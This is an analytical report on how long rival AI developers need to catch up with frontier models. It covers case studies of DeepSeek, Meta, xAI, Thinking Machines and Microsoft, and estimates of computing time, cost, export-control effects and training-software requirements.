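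DeepSeek made R1 from V3, a conventional language model it had released in December 2024, so it did not build a pipeline in those months. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes V3 as a largely successful attempt to catch up with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and that R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴ in all, so the training for reasoning added only about 6%. DeepSeek may also have begun work on reasoning before OpenAI's release, which is when the 4.3 months start.

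Rivals had needed much longer to match GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Closed developers were slow too. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, while o1 led for a little over three months. No later model has led for as long as GPT-4 did.

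The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 depended on a huge pretraining run, for which rivals had to gather chips and data, while o1 depended on a post-training method that rivals could apply to models they already had. Before using R1 as a precedent, a forecaster should check that the rival has its own equivalent of V3.

### Meta's second attempt

Meta is the clearest recent case of an established developer rebuilding. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which scores 133.1 on ECI, compared with 145.1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the AI team from the ground up.

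The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1, almost the same as the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. When Epoch AI recalculated the index with more results, Muse Spark fell to 154.6. On the recalculated scores, the first model to reach its level was GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, which makes the lag four months. The margin of error on each score is several points wide, so a lag of either two or four months is plausible.

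Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company rebuilt its "pretraining stack" over the previous nine months. The post also mentions a new system for reinforcement learning but doesn't say how long that took. Many accounts nonetheless say that Meta rebuilt everything in nine months. Fortune, for instance, applied the figure to Meta's whole "AI stack". Counting back nine months from the release gives a start in about July 2025, which fits the timing of the reorganisation but leaves out the negotiations and hiring that came before it.

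Meta spent those months improving its pretraining recipe. It trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results, and concluded that the new recipe could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the computation. That estimate is Meta's own, but Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured a large improvement in independent tests. It scored Muse Spark at 52 on its Intelligence Index, up from 18 for Maverick, and judged that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in one release. Part of the gain came from reasoning, which Maverick lacked. Meta also acknowledged that Muse Spark was still weak at coding and long autonomous tasks.

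A single good model could be a fluke, so the releases that followed are better evidence that Meta has a pipeline. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September. Artificial Analysis scored the three at 53, 57 and 61 on a later version of the same index. The leader at that time, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66.

The nine months look less impressive if we include the period before them. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 129.1 on ECI, close to the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of that summer. Meta then fell 12 points behind the frontier with Llama 4 and was close again in April 2026. Meta therefore took 21 months to get from one competitive model to the next, even though it had chips, money and staff throughout.

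### Two companies that began without a model

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The company had money and a founding team from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no model of its own. It released Grok-2 in August 2024, 17 months after its founding, then Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025.

Any of Grok-2, Grok 3 and Grok 4 could count as xAI's first competitive model. Epoch AI gives Grok-2 a score of 130.8, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was two months old when Grok-2 came out. But that score is for a December 2024 update, and the original may have been weaker. Grok 3 scored 139.2, below the 142.8 that o1 had reached two months earlier. Grok 4 scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3, which was three months old. xAI therefore took between 17 months (to Grok-2) and 28 months (to Grok 4), depending on how strictly "competitive"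 is defined.

xAI relied heavily on computing power. Grok 3 and R1 came out within a month of each other and have nearly the same ECI score, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computation to train. Grok 3 also took about 12 times as much as Grok-2, from only six months earlier. A rich newcomer may be able to copy this approach, but one that struggles to get chips can't.

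Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with other former OpenAI staff. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reports that the company raised $2 billion in its first five months. It spent part of its first year on Tinker, a service launched in October 2025 that lets customers adapt existing models. It released its own first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about 17 months after its founding.

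That is 17 months after the founding, but the company said it took less than nine months to develop Inkling from scratch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Nine months before the release was mid-October 2025, about when Tinker appeared. John Schulman, one of the company's senior researchers, said that pretraining began in the winter of 2025–26 and that a small team started to train the model for coding, reasoning and agent work in mid-January (Latent Space, 2026).

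The two figures are compatible because the 17 months include about eight months at the start spent raising money, hiring, and building a product that shares some of the software a developer needs for post-training. A newcomer could not skip most of this work, so the 17 months are the better guide for a company with no team, and the nine months for one that has already hired its team and secured its chips.

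Several senior people left for OpenAI in January 2026, as post-training was getting under way, which complicated the project. Fortune suggests that new laboratories may struggle to match the cash that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and that researchers may consider a start-up's stock options riskier. The departures don't seem to have stopped the work, but nobody outside the company knows how much they delayed it.

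Inkling was not a frontier model when it came out, and Thinking Machines did not claim it was. It scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). In early August, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 61. Early testers compared Inkling with Kimi K2.6. If the two are about equal, closed models had reached Inkling's level between August and November 2025, so Inkling was roughly 8 to 11 months behind closed models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company also used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase.

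Inkling fell short of the frontier, so the case shows only that 17 months were not enough for Thinking Machines to catch up with the leaders. Recording 17 months as a completed catch-up would understate the time it needs.

### Microsoft and the choice of start date

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 came out in June 2026, but Microsoft AI's announcement gives no start date, so an outsider has to choose one. The model took 27 months if work began when Microsoft created the Microsoft AI unit in March 2024, or seven months if it began when Microsoft announced a dedicated superintelligence team in November 2025.

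The longer figure, 27 months, is closer to a rebuild time. Microsoft AI had already released an in-house model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, and the five generations of design behind MAI-Thinking-1 would hardly fit into seven months. But Microsoft AI may not have been trying to produce a frontier reasoning model for the whole 27 months, so that figure is best treated as an upper limit.

How close Microsoft came to the frontier is also uncertain, because MAI-Thinking-1 had mixed results against Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model of the same age. On this evidence, the lag was at least four months. Microsoft calls its model medium-sized and may be able to shorten the lag with a larger one.

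### The cases side by side

The table gives two times where a case has two reasonable start dates or two reasonable finish lines.

| Developer and model | When the clock starts | What it already had | Time to release | Lag on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, Gopher (finished December 2020) | GPT-3's publication, May 2020 | Engineers, data and chips | 7 months | None; better than GPT-3 |
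| Meta AI, OPT-175B (May 2022) | GPT-3's publication, or the start of the project | Researchers, chips and free training software | 23 months, or about 78 days of work | 23 months |
| xAI, Grok-2 (August 2024) and Grok 4 (July 2025) | Founding, March 2023 | Money and experienced staff, but no model | 17 months for Grok-2, 28 for Grok 4 | About 2 to 3 months |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | A complete pipeline, and soon a strong base model | 4.3 months | 1 to 4 months |
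| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Start of the pretraining rebuild, about July 2025, or Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Chips, staff, users and the Llama models | 9 or 21 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | New superintelligence team, November 2025, or new AI unit, March 2024 | Chips, money and Copilot's users | 7 or 27 months | At least 4 months |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (July 2026) | Start of work on the model, about October 2025, or founding, February 2025 | Money and former OpenAI staff, but no model | Under 9 or 17 months | About 8 to 11 months |

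The choice of start date changes some of these times by a factor of two to four. For Microsoft, that choice matters more than any difference between companies. Companies usually choose the date themselves and have reason to choose a late one, since a short project makes them look efficient to investors and recruits. Meta and Thinking Machines both published a figure of nine months. Both figures may be accurate, but each leaves out earlier work that a company starting today would have to do.

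A forecaster can reduce this problem by counting from a date that the company can't easily move. For a start-up, the founding date works well. For an established company, the best choice is usually a public reorganisation, a large purchase or the appointment of a new head. In that case, the forecaster should also use a second, earlier date to show how much the answer depends on the choice of date.

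### The cases that never reached a table

Every company in the table released a model. Companies that gave up have no finish date to record, so the table makes rebuilding look quicker and more certain than it is. The best remedy for this survivorship bias is to look for failed attempts.

Rethink Priorities found only two projects that explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3. Meta AI's project succeeded. The other, GPT-NeoX, was run by the volunteer research group EleutherAI. By February 2022 it had produced a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, using about 30% as much computation. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

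Well-funded start-ups have stopped too. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in a single round in June 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, so it evidently did not stop for lack of technical skill. Later that month, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff to start Microsoft AI. They went on to work on Microsoft's models, so Microsoft AI did not start from nothing in 2024. Adept, also founded in 2022, raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI agents, and in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and part of his team.

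Some developers stay in business but fall behind. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024. The November version of that model scores 128.9 on ECI, close to the 129.3 of that summer's GPT-4o. Mistral's next large improvement on the index came in May 2025 with Mistral Medium 3, which scored 135.4, but o3 had already reached 147.3. In less than a year, Mistral had fallen about 12 points behind, almost exactly as far as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta responded with $14.3 billion and a new team, which few companies could afford.

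These failures affect a forecast in a way that a simple average of completion times can't show. The chance that a rival has finished by month *t* is

P(finished by *t*) = P(ever finishes) × P(finished by *t*, if it ever finishes)

Suppose that 70% of companies that try eventually succeed, and that half of those succeed within 17 months. A company's chance of success within 17 months is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when 71% of the eventual successes have happened, and it never reaches 90% because it cannot exceed 70%.

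These cases give only a rough idea of how often to expect success. Of the four well-funded start-ups described above, xAI reached the frontier and stayed near it, Thinking Machines released a respectable model that was well behind the frontier at the time, and Inflection and Adept lost their leaders to larger companies. The true success rate may be lower than one in four, because companies that fail before they announce anything are hard to find. The next comparison shows a better record for an easier goal.

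### Fixed and moving finish lines

The developers in the table had different goals. OPT-175B was meant to match a two-year-old model. Muse Spark had to compete with models that came out while Meta was still training it. DeepSeek needed one new ability. Thinking Machines says it wanted a model that customers could adapt, and it didn't try to top the rankings.

One way to compare the cases is to measure how long each company took to reach the frontier as it stood on the day the company started. The hypothetical company with chips but no language-model team has a fixed target of this kind.

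xAI and Thinking Machines each needed at most 17 months to match the best model available when they started. When xAI began, that model was GPT-4, which scores 126.0 on ECI. xAI's Grok-2 scores almost five points higher, though its original version may have been a little weaker than the one Epoch AI scored. When Thinking Machines began, o1 led with 142.8. Thinking Machines' Inkling has no ECI score here, but testers compared it to Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, so Inkling very probably passed o1 by a wide margin.

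It is a coincidence that the two companies had the same limit, and two cases are a small sample. But the comparison shows how much time the advancing frontier adds. xAI needed up to 11 more months to match a current leading model, and Thinking Machines had not done so when it released Inkling. The frontier moves quickly enough to explain this. Epoch AI found that it has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At the recent rate, the frontier would rise about 20 points while a newcomer spent 17 months building its first model, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

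Inflection also looks more successful by this measure, because a model close to GPT-4 was better than anything available when the company began in 2022. Three of the four start-ups therefore reached their fixed target, which is why the calculation above uses 70%. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 50% or 90%.

### What the cases imply for a new forecast

A reasonable estimate for a rich newcomer with a fixed target is 12 to 24 months, if it finishes at all. The lower end assumes three months to assemble a team and then the nine months that Thinking Machines reported. The upper end allows for one serious failure, such as having to repeat a pretraining run.

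If the completion times are spread evenly over that range and 70% of such companies succeed, the chance of success reaches 50% after about 21 months and never reaches 90%. An official who needs a 90% figure would have to argue that this company is much less likely to give up than the start-ups were. That argument is reasonable for a profitable company that can pay for the whole project, because it doesn't depend on new investors, but its managers could still change their minds and end the project.

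Unlike xAI and Thinking Machines when they started, the hypothetical company already has its chips running, which should save time. But both start-ups began with people who had trained large language models at the best laboratories, and the company has none, which should add time. There is no strong reason to raise or lower the range before timing the separate parts.

A newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders as they keep improving should expect to take about two years or more. xAI took 17 to 28 months with an exceptional amount of computing power, and no other start-up in this group has caught up.

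For an established developer, the time to rebuild depends on how much of its pipeline still works. If it has a strong base model and lacks only a new training method, R1 suggests about four to five months. If it has to rebuild pretraining but keeps its chips, its data and many of its people, Meta's case suggests nine months, and 6 to 12 is a fair range. If its next generation of models fails, as Llama 4 did, the whole effort is more likely to take about two years. Both Meta and Mistral had such a failure within a year of being close to the frontier, so a forecaster should give it a substantial probability, perhaps one in four, even for a company with every advantage.

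## Estimating the time to obtain computing power

To train a frontier model, a rival must get chips, run experiments on them for months, and then do the final training run. The time for the final run is the easiest to calculate, but it is rarely the longest of the three steps.

### How long the final run takes

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The length of the run is

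duration = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Suppose a rival has 8,192 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. The same run would take

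5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8,192 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 million seconds ≈ 20 days

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 17 times as large, but a developer that can afford one usually has more chips. On 100,000 of the same chips it would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A forecaster can roughly check a FLOP estimate by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, and its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens. That comes to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate, and the original training of Kimi K2 accounts for most of the rest. At the speed assumed above, Moonshot AI therefore needed only about ten days of pretraining to turn Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5, but a newcomer would first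 have to train an equivalent of Kimi K2.

Assuming 40% utilisation is optimistic for some chips. *Kimi K2.5* states that Moonshot AI used Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections to other chips than the better-known H100. In an Epoch AI analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on H800s. At those rates, the 20 days would become 24 to 55 days.

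Chips also have several peak speeds, because they calculate faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an H800 with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who applies the higher speed to a 16-bit run will underestimate its duration by about a third.

Reinforcement learning takes longer per operation because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so both ranges should be treated as rough. If a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations go to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, pretraining and reinforcement learning take 23 days each, and the whole run lasts 46 days instead of 29.

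### How many operations to assume

Developers of closed models usually do not disclose how much computation they used for training. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, but labels both figures speculative.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes post-training, and many of the models used "considerably less". A reply to that post notes that "most" allows for exceptions, which may include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

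A rival with worse methods may need more than 10²⁶ operations to reach the same level. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that he can't see their data. Differences in efficiency can be large. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and got a slightly weaker model. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 145 days on the 100,000 chips above.

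The hypothetical company with 50,000 GB200-class chips has ample computing power. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the company could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. Its engineers have never trained a large language model and might manage only 20% utilisation, in which case the run would take 46 days. Better training software would recover some of the lost time.

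### What the whole project costs

A developer also needs chips for experiments, tests and runs that fail. Ben Cottier's cost model, which he built in 2022 to study GPT-3, includes them:

cost = K × FLOP × rental price × discount ÷ utilisation

K is the computing used for the whole project divided by the computing used for the final run. The rental price is the cost of one operation on a chip rented without commitment and running at peak speed. The discount is the fraction of that price the developer pays.

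Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. In 2022, Google Cloud charged about $0.0026 for 10¹⁵ operations on Nvidia's A100 chip, so a perfectly efficient training run at full price would have cost about $816,000. Cottier asked how skilled a team would need to be to rebuild GPT-3 on a given budget.

| | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation | 50% | 30% |
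| K | 2 | 5 |
| Fraction of the rental price paid | 0.30 (owns its chips) | 0.63 (rents for a year) |
| K × discount ÷ utilisation | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Cost | $0.98 million | $8.6 million |

Only the top laboratories could manage the cheaper version, because a K of 2 requires knowing almost exactly how to train the model at the first attempt, and Cottier knew of only one group, at Google, that had reached 50% utilisation. In his view, the more expensive version needed only four people with a combined two years of full-time experience on much smaller models, but their lower skill raised the cost nearly ninefold.

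The dollar figures are out of date. Training Kimi K2.5 took 18 times as many operations as training GPT-3, on newer chips. With Denain and Wu's assumptions of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation, its final training would cost between $7 million and $33 million. Cottier's model also has no term for time. He expected the weaker team to need many more hours of work as well as more money, so a rich newcomer can't assume that a large budget will prevent delays.

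### Experiments use most of the chips

Denain and Wu estimated how much of each developer's research spending on computing went to the final training runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the documents both published before selling shares in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, and compared a year's spending with the cost of the final runs for models released in the year starting one quarter later.

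The final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

These shares correspond to a K of about 4 to 10, compared with Cottier's estimate of 3 for GPT-3. The comparison is loose because a company's yearly budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases. A company that wants only one model could skip some of that work.

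The shares can also be turned into time. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so a share of spending is roughly a share of chip time. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of the operations than of the money. For a timetable this doesn't matter, since a chip running an inefficient experiment is still unavailable for anything else. If the same cluster does all the work,

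total chip time = duration of the final run ÷ its share of spending

For the 20-day run on 8,192 chips, the estimate is three months using MiniMax's share and seven using OpenAI's. For the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, the range is four to ten months. The hypothetical company would need its cluster for about three to eight months, well within the 12 to 24 months that past rebuilds suggest.

A follower may need fewer experiments than the leader because it can see which of the leader's ideas worked, but three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's high share for the final run fits this idea, although Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. A team that has never built a large model also has to learn things that OpenAI's staff already know. One researcher at an AI company told Cottier that such a team might well use ten times as much computing power on preliminary work as on the final run.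 For a newcomer, a final-run share of about 10% is therefore a safer assumption than MiniMax's 22.6%. Better evidence may come if developers report how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

### Renting, buying and building

A rival without chips has to wait for them, and the wait depends mostly on how many it wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave these estimates in 2025:

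| Way of getting more computing power | Investment | Typical wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a new factory for advanced chips | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

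As a rule, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year.

Renting can support a serious developer. MiniMax rents all the computing power it uses for research, and at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour its $141 million would pay for roughly 5,000 to 11,000 H800s for a year. The $30 million in the table is therefore closer to the limit of what a company can rent at short notice than to a limit on renting overall. When Epoch AI made its estimates, Amazon's cloud let customers reserve 512 chips for two weeks at first, and Google's let them reserve up to 1,024. A company that wants 8,000 for a year should allow some months to negotiate a contract.

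Buying chips takes longer because chipmakers have to deliver them. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to one of its clusters, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s.

xAI completed its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. This famous construction time is misleading because xAI was fast mainly by using a disused factory, which let it skip most of the construction. When Epoch AI tracks data centres by satellite, it assumes 150 days between the completion of a roof and first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the chips. A rival might match xAI's time if it already has a suitable building and a power supply, but not if it has to construct the building first.

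Sites that started from empty land have taken one to four years. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for sites that draw a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion site may take four to five years to finish, although Epoch AI expects its first phase to open in January 2028 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*).

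Companies build sites such as Hyperion in stages and can train on the first buildings while work continues on the rest, so the relevant date is usually when enough chips are running for the planned model, not when the whole site is complete. A rival that plans a run of 10²⁶ operations doesn't need a gigawatt. Colossus drew only about 300 megawatts in 2025, after xAI had enlarged it. Epoch AI estimates that a large site typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including the chips, so 300 megawatts would cost about $9 billion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. A start-up with no revenue has less reason to expect that it can raise the money.

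The forecaster can now add the two parts:

time for computing = wait for chips + total chip time

A company that buys 8,192 chips would wait about six months for them and then use them for three to seven months, for a total of about 9 to 13 months. It can shorten this by renting a smaller cluster during the wait and starting its experiments there. A company that builds its own data centre should do the same, because otherwise its researchers would have almost no computing power for a year or more.

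### What export controls add

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections to comply with the first version of those rules. The United States then banned the H800 in 2023.

Chinese companies have enough buildings for data centres but lack good chips to put in them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States, and estimate that building 100 megawatts in China takes 12 months. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*,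 Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds supply.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. It is one of the largest in China by AI computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

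Export controls limit the number of chips a rival can get, so the delay they cause follows from the formulas above and isn't a fixed number of months. Suppose a rival can get only 2,048 chips instead of 8,192. The final run for a model like Kimi K2.5 would take 82 days instead of 20, which is tolerable, but total chip time would rise from 3–7 months to 12–28 months. The rival would probably cut its experiments or train a smaller model rather than accept such a delay, so part of the controls' effect would be a weaker model instead of a later one.

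Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can get around the limit by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, and that China becomes more likely to catch up in chip production over time. Still, in April 2026 it thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Ahmed attributes the forecast lag of up to nine months partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation, so that figure does not measure the effect of the controls alone.

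### Comparing two developers' computing power

For an established rival, the forecaster can start from the ratio between its computing power and the leader's. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Its figures are $6.8 billion for Anthropic, $180 million for nine months of MiniMax and $192 million for six months of Z.ai. At those rates, the two Chinese companies would have spent about $620 million over a full year, or about one-eleventh of Anthropic's spending.

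That ratio includes the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic has many more of them. It falls to about 7 if we count only computing for research and training. But this compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and they are separate companies that each have to build their own models. Anthropic's research computing cost about 11 times as much as Z.ai's and 22 times as much as MiniMax's. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less reliable than the Chinese companies' audited figures.

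Anthropic's spending has since grown quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Unless the Chinese companies' spending has grown as fast, the ratio is now higher.

### Turning a ratio into months

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still reach the leader's present level, because better methods keep lowering the amount of computation needed. The question is how long it takes for the requirement to fall by a factor of ten. If it falls by the same factor every year, then

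months = 12 × log(computing ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains the method: put many models on one scale of capability, add data on how much computation each took to train, and work out how much of the improvement over time came from more computation and how much from better software. With a sixfold gain, a tenfold gap is worth

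12 × log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 15 months

Other estimates of the gain are lower. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts it at threefold a year. At that rate, the same gap equals 25 months of gains.

The formula assumes that the rival's computing power stays the same while the rival catches up. If it grows, the forecaster should multiply the yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in computing power. A rival that doubles its chips every year while methods become six times as efficient gets 12 times as much useful computation each year as the year before.

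| Leader's advantage in computing power | Threefold gain, rival's chips fixed | Sixfold gain, rival's chips fixed | Sixfold gain, rival's chips double yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 30 times | 37 months | 23 months | 16 months |

Measured lags are shorter than most of these figures. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and 14 at most. It estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, which the formula converts into a lag of 16 months with a sixfold gain. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, the first model to outscore it on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

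Growth in the rival's own computing power explains part of the difference, and copying probably explains more. The efficiency gain describes progress across the whole field, but a follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. Epoch AI guesses that this distillation cuts the computation needed several-fold. If copying makes each of the rival's chips as useful as three, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3, and a rival that also doubles its chips each year catches up in about six months. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that a tenfold gap in computing power is compatible with a lag of six or seven months.

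Leaders also don't put all of their extra computing power into one model. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on computing in 2026 and still trained most of its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The rest of its computing power went to customers, experiments and other models. The ratio between two developers' computing budgets can therefore be much larger than the ratio between the computing used in their final training runs.

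Some errors in the conversion make the estimated time too short. Certain methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones, so the leader gains more from them than the rival does. Leaders also keep some methods secret, and a rival gets no benefit from those until it rediscovers them. This may matter more in future. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on training methods, and the developer with the best AI would see those gains first.

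Kaplan's disclosure adds a further uncertainty, because outsiders estimate the efficiency gain from guesses about training computation. If they have overestimated the computation used for recent models by more than for older ones, the true gain is faster than sixfold a year, and a given gap corresponds to fewer months. At tenfold a year, a tenfold gap would correspond to 12 months.

The conversion is most useful when a rival cannot add computing power, for example because of export controls, and cannot copy the leader's model. If the rival is still adding chips and can study the leader's releases, a measured lag is the better starting point.

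## Estimating the time to build the training software

The 23-day estimate for the hypothetical company's training run assumes software that can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one model. The company has the chips but not the software. The time needed to build the software depends on how much of it the company can get for free and how many faults appear only when thousands of chips run together.

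### What the software has to do

A frontier model is too large for one chip. Microsoft AI's base model has about a trillion parameters. During training, each parameter needs about 12 bytes of memory, four for its value and eight for running averages that guide the updates. That comes to 12 terabytes, and a GB200 chip holds less than 0.2 terabytes, so storing these numbers alone takes about 60 chips.

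Engineers divide the work in four main ways and usually combine several of them:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to learn from. The groups then average their updates, so the copies stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication across several chips. They exchange partial results in every layer of the model, so they need very fast connections.
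- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- Expert parallelism suits models that contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It spreads the experts over many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Microsoft AI spread the 512 experts in a layer over 64 chips in one rack and used data parallelism between racks, which kept the heaviest traffic on the fastest connections. The best layout changes with the model. The fourth generation of the design had more experts, and utilisation fell from 22% to 16% before engineers brought it back to 20%. The engineers added more than 20 speed improvements across all the generations.

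The final run also achieved about 20%, half of what the 23-day estimate assumes. A forecaster should therefore allow 46 days even for a competent team, and more for a novice one.

Because chips fail, the software must regularly save a checkpoint, a complete record from which training can resume. The checkpoint includes the parameters, the running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. Microsoft AI's software copies all this to ordinary memory, then writes it to storage while training continues.

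The software also has to find faulty hardware. Some faults crash the job, but others slow the whole cluster or make a chip produce wrong numbers without warning. Microsoft AI tests each machine alone, then each rack, then some of the links between racks. It uses only 64 of the 72 chips in a rack and keeps the rest as spares. With the same policy, the company with 50,000 chips could use about 44,000 in one run.

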